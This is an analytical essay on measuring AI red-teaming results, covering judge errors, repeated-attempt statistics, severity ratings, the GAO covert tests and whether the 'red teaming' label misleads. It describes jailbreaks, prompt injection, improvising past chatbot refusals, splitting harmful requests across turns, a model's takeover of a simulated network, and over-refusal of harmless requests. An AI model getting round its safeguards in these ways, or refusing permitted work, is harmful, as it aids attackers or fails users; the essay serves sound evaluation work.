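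The judges differed in which replies they counted as harmful, not just in how many, so strictness alone doesn't explain their different scores. The classifier gave the translation attack a success rate of 62.7%, far higher than the chat model did. For an attack built on nested fictional scenes, the classifier's rate was zero and the chat model's was 37.3%.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes when each request gets one try:

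expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α (alpha) is the true success rate, the one a perfect judge would find on average. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The first term of the sum covers the successes the judge correctly identifies, and the second covers its false positives.

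In their example, two AI systems are equally vulnerable. The judge labels 80% of the replies from each system correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

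Out of 1,000 attacks on each of two systems, 500 really succeed. On System A, the judge catches 380 of these and adds 80 false alarms, for a measured success rate of 46%. On System B, it catches 450 and adds 150 false alarms, for a rate of 60%. A buyer who saw only these rates would think System A was clearly safer. Learning that the judge was equally accurate on both systems would not correct the mistake.

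A tester who knows the judge's true and false positive rates for each system can correct the error. Rearranging the formula gives α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 0.50 for both systems. To find the judge's rates, people have to label a sample of each system's replies by hand, and Chouldechova and colleagues report that jailbreak studies rarely do this.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, as they should be for a well-protected model. If 1% of attacks actually succeed, and the judge correctly flags 90% of those successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the expected reported success rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 5.9%. Roughly 85% of the reported successes would be false alarms, and the model would look almost six times as vulnerable as it is.

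*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured the errors of four automated judges against human majority votes on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the replies that people considered successful attacks, but 16.5% of its flags were false alarms. The other three judges, all chat models, raised few false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the real successes. For every 100 real successes in this set, the classifier would have reported about 117, and the worst chat model six or seven.

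A judge's mistakes can also depend on the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. The choice of judge therefore changed which of these two models appeared safer.

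The attack can also mislead the judge. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to the request, and the model may respond with confused text that a judge takes for compliance. A judge can also mistake a harmful reply for a harmless one. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, adding harmless framing around a harmful reply, without changing the harmful part, reversed the verdicts of chat models acting as judges between 57% and 100% of the time. Much of this effect came from a single sentence of refusal at the start.

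Repeated tries make false alarms more likely, just as they do successes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless replies. With that many tries per request, a model that gave only harmless replies would appear to fail on nearly every request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that attacks can accumulate false positives by generating many candidates, so it is often unclear whether a new attack is better at breaking models or at exploiting judges.

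Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at an ordinary level of randomness. In their single-try test, the success rate was zero according to all three judges. After 100 tries, it was 100% according to the phrase search, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the chat model. One of the researchers read the replies and informally estimated the rate at about 42%. Repetition therefore seems to have had a large real effect, and the more lenient judges made it look about twice as large. The classifier came from Huang's 2023 paper, as did the judge behind the 0.83 in Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment, so the 0.83 is probably too high as well.

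### From one try to fifty

The same arithmetic applies to Gray Swan's single-attempt figure of 1.4% for chemical weapons requests. If each try had an independent 1.4% chance of success, 50 tries per request would produce at least one success for about 51% of requests (1 − 0.986^50). This estimate assumes that the chance is the same for every request and every try, and that the tries are independent. Both assumptions are probably false.

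The first is that all requests are equally hard. Suppose instead that one request in ten succeeds 14% of the time and the other nine never succeed. The average for a single try is still 1.4%. After 50 tries, nearly all the easy requests will have succeeded and none of the others, so the total will stay at about 10% however long the attacker continues. The risk is also very uneven, because someone who wants one of the easy answers will almost certainly get it.

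Published results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, show this kind of levelling off for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100, probably because the attacks still failing by then had little chance of ever working.

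Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extrapolate better by giving each request its own chance of success. They assume these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that can describe a list with many hard requests and a few easy ones. When the number of tries N is large, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a is fitted to the data. If a is 0.4, ten times as many tries reduce that share by about 60%. Under the simple formula, the share would fall much faster.

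Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by about 12 points. They also found that an attack with a lower success rate on the first try can overtake another within 15 tries, so a ranking based on single tries may change when more are allowed. Their method needs the results for each request, so it can't be applied to a published average such as 1.4% alone.

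The other doubtful assumption is that the attacker learns nothing between tries. A person who gets a refusal can change the wording, split the request into parts or try another approach, so the fiftieth try may have a much better chance than the first. This could push the true figure above 51%. Srivastava and colleagues describe research in which attackers who adapted to each defence beat a wide range of recent defences more than 90% of the time, although tests with fixed attacks had put the success rates near zero. In *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Conley and Chang of Cisco also report that the ranking of the models they tested changed when they added attacks spread over several messages to single-message ones.

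Even a full curve of success rate against number of attempts describes only one setting. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. All four figures are attack success rates for the same model, so a company could truthfully report 0% and leave out the others.

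### Looking for examples

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their criticism to red teaming that produces success rates for comparison. Much red teaming aims instead to find examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody expected. One example proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can start fixing it without knowing how often it occurs. Rehberger's small sample was enough to show that Claude Code could be hijacked, which was the important finding.

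A team that finds twelve jailbreaks in a week has given the developer twelve things to fix. But the count is weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed, because the testers chose their attempts to find problems, not to represent what attackers do. It is also a poor way to compare two models, since the team may have been more skilled, or had more time, when it tested one of them.

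## Rating how serious a finding is

A team with twelve jailbreaks and a week to fix them needs severity ratings to decide where to start. A severity rating is a judgement of how much harm a finding could do. It is made after the test and is separate from it, so two people can rate the same finding differently. A rating can also go out of date when the finding hasn't changed, for example if a freely available model starts giving the same answer. An attack success rate doesn't account for severity, so a reply that insults the user counts the same as one that explains how to grow a pathogen.

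### What goes into a rating

A rating depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely someone is to cause it, how much the model adds to what was already available, and how easily the developer can fix the flaw. Suppose testers get a bank's help assistant to write a message in the bank's style asking customers to confirm their passwords. The bank asks its head of fraud and an outside AI researcher to rate the finding.

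| | Head of fraud | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the harm? | Severe: one good message can empty hundreds of accounts. | Moderate: the bank caps transfers and refunds most victims. |
| How likely is it? | Very likely: criminals write to our customers every day. | Unlikely: few criminals would plan a fraud in a chat window that the bank can read. |
| How much does the assistant add? | A lot: it knows our products and our tone. | Almost nothing: any free model can write this message. |
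| How easy is the repair? | Easy: block every message that mentions a password. | Hard: a reworded request will get past the block. |

Neither rater disputes what the testers found. Some of their disagreements could be settled with evidence, such as the bank's records of past fraud or an experiment comparing the assistant's messages with a free model's. A threat model would help with the second row, where the raters are probably imagining different criminals.

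Small disagreements between raters can also compound. Suppose raters estimate expected harm by multiplying the size of the harm, its probability, and the share of it that the model is responsible for. If one rater's estimate of each factor is three times as high as another's, their result will be 27 times as high. Ease of repair doesn't belong in this calculation. It affects how long the flaw stays open, and a developer may sensibly fix a minor flaw first if the repair takes ten minutes.

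Published disputes are often about how much the model adds. RAND (2024) had teams plan biological attacks on paper, some with language models and some without. The models produced what RAND called "unfortunate outputs", but these mostly mirrored information easy to find on the internet, so RAND judged that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk. Scientists who later tested public chatbots and shared their transcripts with the New York Times were more worried. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the experts thought a major attack remained unlikely but that AI could lower the barrier for people with scientific training or bad intentions. The companies answered that their tools don't provide enough information to cause real harm.

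### What computer security's score measures

Since 2005, security teams have had a common scale for rating software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an association of security teams, maintains the scale, which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more is "critical", 7.0 to 8.9 is "high", 4.0 to 6.9 is "medium", and 0.1 to 3.9 is "low".

The score that people usually quote is the base score, which describes the flaw itself and not the organisation that has it. One part of it covers how hard the flaw is to exploit: whether an attacker can do it over the internet or must touch the machine, and whether it takes special conditions, an existing account or a victim who clicks on something. The other part covers the damage to confidentiality (reading data), integrity (changing data) and availability (keeping the system running). In version 3.1, the base score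 for a flaw whose effects stay within one system is

6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. The other four values stand for attack vector, attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction, and they are larger when the attack is easier. A flaw that gives any stranger on the internet full control, without an account or a careless victim, gets 5.87 for damage and 3.89 for ease of attack, which rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker has to be physically at the machine, the same flaw gets 6.8. If there is no damage at all, the score is set to zero.

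Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced this formula with a table built from experts' comparisons, but it asks for much the same information.

FIRST's user guide warns that the base score measures severity, not risk. Risk also depends on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and on what the affected machine is for. A flaw rated 9.8 on a disconnected test computer can wait. FIRST provides extra measures for these factors, but the organisation running the machine has to fill in some of them, and many never do. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014, let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of a large share of the web's secure servers. Its base score under the version then in use was 5.0, a "medium", because an attacker could read only pieces of memory and couldn't change anything.

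The scale fits AI findings badly. A chatbot that explains how to build a bomb has leaked no private data and is still running normally, so a strict rater could enter "none" for all three kinds of damage and give it a score of zero. CVSS also doesn't measure how much the attacker gained compared with other sources. That comparison matters a great deal for bomb instructions, which may also be in a library, but hardly at all for a flaw in a bank's server, which opens up something the attacker couldn't otherwise reach.

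### Thresholds for a whole model

AI developers also rate entire models by checking whether a model's abilities have crossed a threshold the company set in advance. Each threshold is tied to precautions the company has promised to take. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

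Under that version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

No test result directly settles whether that definition is met. The AI Security Institute says that GPT-6.2 Astra's takeover of its simulated company network supports the Critical rating, and the model was indeed given little more than a goal. But somebody still had to decide whether a network with no human defenders and some missing updates counts as a hardened target, and readers who agree on every fact about the test can disagree about that.

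The rating also depends on what the company does when it is unsure. OpenAI took extra precautions with GPT-6 Astra because it might be Critical. A company that waited for proof would have rated the same evidence lower. OpenAI's policy will produce some false alarms, but waiting for proof will make some alarms late, which is much worse if the threshold is in the right place.

A threshold covers only the harms that the company chose to list. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI's revised policy concentrated on "specific risks that matter most" and explicitly excluded abuses involving persuasion. The policy also focused on releases that could plausibly reach a threshold not already covered by an existing report on safeguards. So a model may have no rating for political manipulation, and a minor update may have no new rating at all, which is different from having a low rating.

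Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. It already treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

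The doubt is reasonable. Testers can check a model's answers about a known pathogen against the literature, but nobody has the correct answers for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, and nobody can responsibly build one to find out. Testers have to test easier, related skills and infer the rest. That works reasonably well while models improve gradually, because the results for the last few models show roughly how capable the next one should be. It works worst for a sudden jump in capability, which is when a warning would be most useful. Someone can therefore agree that Mythos 5.2 is below the line without trusting the same tests for its successor.

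### The GAO's covert tests

At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, judged for itself what public chatbots would help with. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026, GAO-27-108814), is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that Hassan will lead the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January and plans hearings on AI.

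GAO picked Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, the four platforms with the most users as of April 2026. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and called them Platforms A to D in the results.

Brinsa (2026) describes that spring's tests in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. The investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They began with prompts written in advance, based on material from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies. These failed on all four platforms, but the investigators then succeeded on each by improvising in response to its answers. They had planned to stop when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours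 without any. Each platform produced some in less than 12 hours, though GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

A test that consisted only of the prewritten prompts would have reported four sets of safeguards that held.

All four platforms suggested a method of attack and specific places. Both bomb plans included an exact date and time, and one of the grid plans suggested a season. Every platform's safeguards also reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. Brinsa adds that one company suspended the investigators' account after testing ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. Suspending an account may still stop a real plot, since an attacker needs time to act, but the attacker keeps any information already copied.

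GAO then checked the information. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department and, according to Brinsa, a specialist at an association of electric companies. They found and photographed suggested materials, checked whether buying them would be reported to the authorities, and visited suggested locations. They did not build a device, and they could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

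Mascaro reports that these checks found roads in the wrong place in one plan and, at another site, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. GAO still judged all four sets of information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Brinsa quotes its definition of "viable" as meaning that a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided". The definition did not cover whether the attack would succeed, which would also depend on things like traffic, weather and the police. An attacker could find out about a wall by visiting the site, as GAO's investigators did, so such errors lower the severity only a little. An error in the instructions for a device might lower it much more, but those instructions were the part GAO could least safely check.

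GAO says the chatbots provided no new information but turned what was already available into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. RAND had also found little new in its chatbots' answers, and took that as a reason for a low rating. GAO gave more weight to the time saved, and a plot that takes an afternoon may attract people who would have given up after a month of reading. Both positions are reasonable, but GAO's has less evidence behind it. None of its four tests had people do the same planning with a search engine, so "weeks or months" is an estimate.

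### What the GAO did not show

GAO's results can't be used to rank the companies. GAO did not publish which platform was which, and ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that GAO ran the experiment only once with each. Even a reader who knew the names couldn't compare a platform tested with the bomb scenario to one tested with the grid scenario. The time each took would also be a poor guide, because the investigators improvised and may have got better as they went along.

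One success is also weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work. A platform that failed against only one determined user in 20 would still have a 5% chance of failing a single test. The four results together are stronger evidence. If all four platforms had the same chance of failing, and that chance was below about 47%, all four would have failed less than 5% of the time. So investigators like GAO's probably didn't need rare luck to get through, at least on those versions of the products.

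Those versions are now out of date. Google told GAO that the tests involved earlier models, and all four companies say they have improved their models or safeguards since the spring. Anthropic wrote that it takes the finding seriously and doesn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, but that it could not verify GAO's findings. Better safeguards may well have changed the outcome, but showing that would take another covert test, preferably several on each platform, covering both scenarios.

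GAO also didn't measure how likely anyone is to attempt such an attack. It chose the two scenarios because they would be terrible, so it had already judged the level of harm to be high before testing began. The tests added evidence that a person without special access could get usable help.

### Three replies out of 325

According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies from the testing and found that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy. GAO instead looked at what ChatGPT had provided over the whole test and judged it viable for an attack. Counted by test, that is one failure out of one, or 100%.

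The two figures don't contradict each other. They differ partly because of the unit being rated, since someone who needs ten facts can ask for them one at a time, and each answer may be harmless alone. They also differ because OpenAI asked whether a reply broke its policy, while GAO asked whether a person could act on the information. A reply that names a public building and the date of a concert breaks no sensible policy, but it can still be part of a plan.

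The figures don't show how the plan came about. The three bad replies may have contained everything dangerous, in which case OpenAI needs to fix the safeguards that missed them. Or the plan may have come mostly from the other 322 replies, in which case a filter that judges one reply at a time could work perfectly and still not prevent it. The second possibility is more worrying, because the fix would have to track the purpose of a whole conversation. An outsider would need the transcript to know which happened, and GAO has good reason not to publish it.

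*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, a company that sells red teaming to AI developers, deals with part of this. Scale's graders give each conversation two scores. The first rates what the user asked for, and graders decide it from the user's words alone, before they read the reply, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look malicious and a harmless answer makes a malicious question look innocent. This score doesn't change if the user claims to be a professional tester or gives the request a fictional setting.

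The second score measures how much closer the model brought the user to causing harm. Graders ask what the user would still have to supply. A user with an explanation of an attack must still write the code and find a target, while a user with working code only needs to find a target. Graders judge the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool get the same score as the complete tool.

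The two scores together give a severity of P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less the model has to provide before it fails. For example, a working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked for help checking their own code, but a critical one if the user named a victim. Scale also writes four versions of a request on the same topic, from harmless to harmful, and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model also fails if it refuses a legitimate request, since most people who ask about security are defending something.

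This is a clear improvement on counting bad replies. Under rules like these, a conversation that ended in a viable bomb plan could not pass just because 322 of its replies were acceptable. But the rules don't cover everything that goes into a severity rating. Asking what the user still has to supply measures how much work remains before the harm, but not how much of the help already given was available from a search engine or a free download. The scores also don't measure how many people are likely to try. And an attacker can get around a rule that rates each conversation separately by splitting the job between several conversations or accounts.

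Scale's own headline figures don't use the whole method either. In September 2026 it sent 1,849 requests about cyber misuse to six models. The worst, an open-weight model, gave violating replies to 44%, every closed model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%. Each request was a single message, and a language model judged whether the reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The percentages therefore have the same unit as OpenAI's three in 325, and they depend on an automated judge that can be wrong. A model that scored under 1% could still assemble an attack tool piece by piece over several messages, which this test would not detect.

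## Does the shared name mislead? The argument step by step

Critics think that using one name for such different tests does harm. Their argument has four premises:

1. The name "red teaming" covers activities that answer different questions.
2. Company reports and government rules use the name without specifying the activity.
3. Readers then infer more about a model's safety than the work supports.
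4. That mistaken inference changes decisions, such as whether to release, buy or regulate a model.

The argument needs all four steps. People could, for example, misunderstand the term completely and still make the same decisions. The evidence is strong for the early steps and gets much weaker towards the last.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises described as red teaming from the term's first years of wide use: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the public competition at DEF CON. They found them by searching for news stories and published reports, so the sample leaves out any exercise a company kept private.

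The six had little in common. Some were a single round of testing, while in others the testers used early results to decide what to try next. One looked at risks to national security, but broad aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour were more common. Some early testers used the name "red teaming" for work that was mostly capability discovery, meaning open-ended experiments to learn what the base model could do.

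The testers also differed, and this affected what they could find.

| Testers | Time and access | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Few time limits; sometimes a version without safeguards | Harms outside their own fields |
| Crowdworkers or event visitors | About 30 to 50 minutes per task; the ordinary interface only | Harms that take long to produce |
| Other language models | Limited mainly by computing power; usually full access to the model's weights | Harms that the scoring program never learned to recognise |

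In one exercise, testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. That is sensible for someone with half an hour, but it leaves harder subjects almost untested.

Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by approach and by the risk studied. "Brute force" means that people write and judge the prompts, and "brute force with AI" means that a model helps them. In an algorithmic search, a program keeps changing a prompt until the system fails. A targeted attack focuses on one part or weakness of the system, such as its training data or its poor performance in a less common language.

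A risk is "dissentive" if people disagree about what it is or how bad it is, as they do about hate speech. It is "consentive" if everyone agrees that the output is unacceptable, as with leaked private information.

| Approach | Dissentive | Consentive | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Brute force with AI | 23 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| Algorithmic search | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
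| Targeted attack | 19 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 69 | 19 | 14 | 2 | 104 |

Two thirds of the papers looked only at risks that people disagree about. Feffer and colleagues think this effort is misplaced, since it can produce models that refuse harmless requests while more clear-cut dangers get less attention. Their division between dissentive and consentive risks is debatable, though. They class bomb-building instructions as dissentive because the information is on Wikipedia and some people would accept the answer in some contexts. They class code with security holes as consentive, although a computer security teacher might want such code.

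The table of 104 papers shows how varied the field was, but it doesn't show that all the researchers used the same name for their work. Feffer and colleagues searched for "jailbreak" as well as "red-teaming", and they included jailbreak research because its techniques are similar. Some of the papers propose defences. The table also doesn't separate tests of what a model can do from tests of whether its safeguards hold, because both can use any of the four approaches.

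There is better evidence that the name itself was too broad, and some of it comes from the companies. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card already described the term as covering work that might be better called "stress-testing" or "boundary-testing". They also interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, and found that even "adversarial" has two meanings in this field. It can refer to a malicious person trying to break in or break the law, or to any test under unusual conditions, including one for factual mistakes.

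Google made the same complaint when NIST asked for public comments on the 2023 executive order. According to Feffer and colleagues, Google wrote that people often use the term "as a catch-all" for all sorts of safety testing, and called this confusing and possibly counterproductive.

A broad name also has advantages. It brought chemists, lawyers, hackers and students into the testing of AI, and few of them would have come if the work had a narrow technical name such as "refusal-robustness evaluation". In all six exercises, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea", but they object to using such a loose idea in regulation and ask whether it is "a vague practice better suited to rallying than to rule-making". This distinction seems right, because a vague name does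 little harm on a conference poster, where nobody relies on it to know what a model will do.

### What reports and rules leave out

In three of the six exercises, the organisers published examples of the harmful output they had found. They released a full set of 38,961 attacks for one exercise and only a selection for the other two. There was no standard for what a red-team report should contain, and none of the six gave the full cost of the work.

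Leaving out harmful examples is often reasonable. Anthropic had good reason not to publish its model's answers about pathogens. But a company can withhold the answers and still say which version it tested, whether the filters were on, how long the testers had and which harms they didn't look at. Feffer and colleagues argue that a report should include major risks that the testers knowingly left untested. Including them would take almost no effort and give an attacker very little information.

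The reports were also vague about fixes. Some proposed fixes were concrete, but others were only ideas for future research, and it was often hard to tell whether a problem had been resolved. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites its testing as assurance without giving details of what it found or fixed.

Government rules have been uneven. The 2023 order defined red teaming loosely but required some developers to hand over their results. The European Union's AI Act, which member governments formally adopted in May 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to disclose their adversarial testing. Singh and colleagues count this as a mandate for red teaming. Requiring developers to describe their testing partly makes up for the vague term, at least for the officials who receive the description.

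A clearer definition wouldn't necessarily bring more disclosure. Google complained about the catch-all, but in the same comments it asked for outside red teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible". It also argued that companies need not publish most of the weaknesses they find, unless users have to act or somebody has already exploited them.

Since then, some developers have become much more specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for fixed lists of jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns, and prompt injection. Other sections cover alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour, and dangerous capabilities. In the safety overview, OpenAI bases its claim of greater robustness on "internal and external jailbreak testing", a far more informative description than "red teaming". The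 biology testers at SecureBio listed the safeguards on each version of GPT-6.2 Astra they tested.

The complaint that reports mention red teaming without describing what was done was largely true of the published cases in 2024. It is no longer true of the best primary documents, but it still applies to summaries of them. The Congressional Research Service's account of the June 2026 order, for example, refers to companies' "red-teaming results" without saying which tests produced them. Most people will learn about the testing from such summaries because the primary documents are long. The chapter on dangerous capabilities in the GPT-6 Astra card starts on page 71.

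### What zero failures can show

Suppose a report does say that testers tried to make a model fail and couldn't. If they drew n attempts at random from the situations the model will face, and each has the same probability p of a failure, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this probability equal to 0.05. For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

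| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

A thousand clean attempts may be enough testing when the failure is a rude reply. But they can't rule out a failure rate of 3,000 in a million, which would be alarming if the failure were help with a weapon. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean attempts.

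Even these bounds depend on random sampling, but red teamers choose their attempts to find problems. A clean result can therefore be more reassuring than the formula suggests, because a month of failed attempts by skilled people is better evidence than a clean record among ordinary users who never tried to cause problems. It can also be less reassuring, because many attempts may be variations on the same idea. If 1,000 attempts consist of ten ideas in 100 wordings each, and each idea works in every wording or in none, the testers have run only ten trials. The upper bound on the share of such ideas that would work is then about 26%, not 0.3%. The formula also doesn't cover an attacker with a different kind of idea, as Rehberger's attack on Claude Code showed.

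All six of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied found problems, so clean results weren't the usual outcome. A reader of those reports is more likely to think "they found the problems and fixed them", but this inference also has a gap. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. This is a good way to check that a fix lasts, but it can't show how many weaknesses remain undiscovered.

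Two independent teams could give a rough estimate of that number. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of what the first team found, so its 15 may be about a quarter of all the weaknesses, which would make 60 in total. The teams found 30 different ones between them, so about 30 would be left. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. If the developer fixed only the weaknesses the teams found, it would still be accurate to say "The model was red-teamed and the developer fixed the issues."

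### How people read seals, labels and audits

So readers *could* infer too much. Knowing whether they do requires evidence about how people behave, and the closest evidence comes from other kinds of assurance.

Online trust seals are badges that websites display to show that an outside body has approved them. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, with uncertified sites, using separate data on which sites were safe. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The issuers did little checking, so a seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from one.

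Edelman's result shows that a badge that is easy to get can end up meaning the opposite of what it appears to mean. It doesn't show that anyone was fooled, because he measured websites and not their visitors. This exact effect is unlikely among the leading AI companies. They all test their models and say so, so the claim doesn't distinguish one company from another. The effect could well happen among smaller vendors, where a firm with a weak product can buy a quick scan and advertise it.

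Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues did study readers in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They interviewed 12 people and surveyed another 302, chosen to match the census, about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels raised people's trust and their willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data security much more than worries about how well the system worked.

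If an audit is thorough, people should trust the product more after seeing the label, so an increase in trust doesn't by itself show over-trust. A test for over-trust would vary the quality of the audit behind the label and measure whether people's trust changed with it. The study also concerned certification, in which an outside body states that a product has met a standard. "Red-teamed" doesn't mean that a product has met a standard, and it is unclear whether readers notice the difference.

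Research on financial audits comes closer to the problem. Accountants have worried for decades about an "expectation gap" between what the public thinks auditors do and what they do. In a New Zealand survey published in 1993, Brenda Porter attributed about 16% of the gap to auditors not doing their existing duties properly, 34% to people expecting things that no auditor could reasonably provide, and 50% to duties that would have been reasonable but that the professional standards didn't include.

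If red teaming is anything like this, blaming careless testers or naive readers would miss about half of the problem. Expectations are also harder to judge in red teaming than in auditing. Researchers can compare what people expect of an auditor with written standards, but a red-team exercise has no agreed standard, so it is hard to say whether someone who expects it to cover election fraud is being unreasonable.

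The claim that readers infer too much from AI red-teaming reports is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have tested it. Feffer and colleagues suggest that red teaming is more subjective and exploratory than the people relying on it may realise. They inferred this from how others recommend red teaming, without asking any readers. In a cheap experiment, researchers could give one group the sentence "the model was red-teamed before release", another a two-line description of the actual test, and a third nothing, then ask everyone how likely the model is to help with a given crime.

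Specialists may be a partial exception. The companies that commented to NIST knew the term was ambiguous, and OpenAI and Mozilla both asked for separate evaluation of models and of whole systems. People who run these tests for a living are unlikely to take "red-teamed" to mean "safe", though they can still mistake one test for another, as CSET reported. But specialists are a small part of the audience, and other readers, such as a hospital manager choosing an AI assistant for patients or a legislator's aide with an hour to write a briefing, have to rely on somebody else's summary.

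### Is the name at fault, or the work?

Matteo Dora puts the blame elsewhere in *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*. He has built automated testing tools at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, and recorded an early online course on the subject. He admits that his tools made it easy to run a set of hostile prompts, collect the replies, produce a nice report and call it red teaming, a practice he now criticises.

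He compares this to running a vulnerability scanner, and thinks everyone should do it as a first step. The difficult part is understanding a particular system and its users well enough to imagine failures that aren't on anybody's checklist. He doesn't object to AI people borrowing the term, since computer security had borrowed it from the military. He thinks the field needs "just a bit of honesty about what we do", not better terminology.

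He is right that shallow work is a large part of the problem, and his testimony carries some weight because he used to sell the product. A vendor could attach a new word to the same set of prompts. But he advises anyone who hears that a system "has been red teamed" to ask what that means, which concedes that the meaning isn't clear from the phrase alone.

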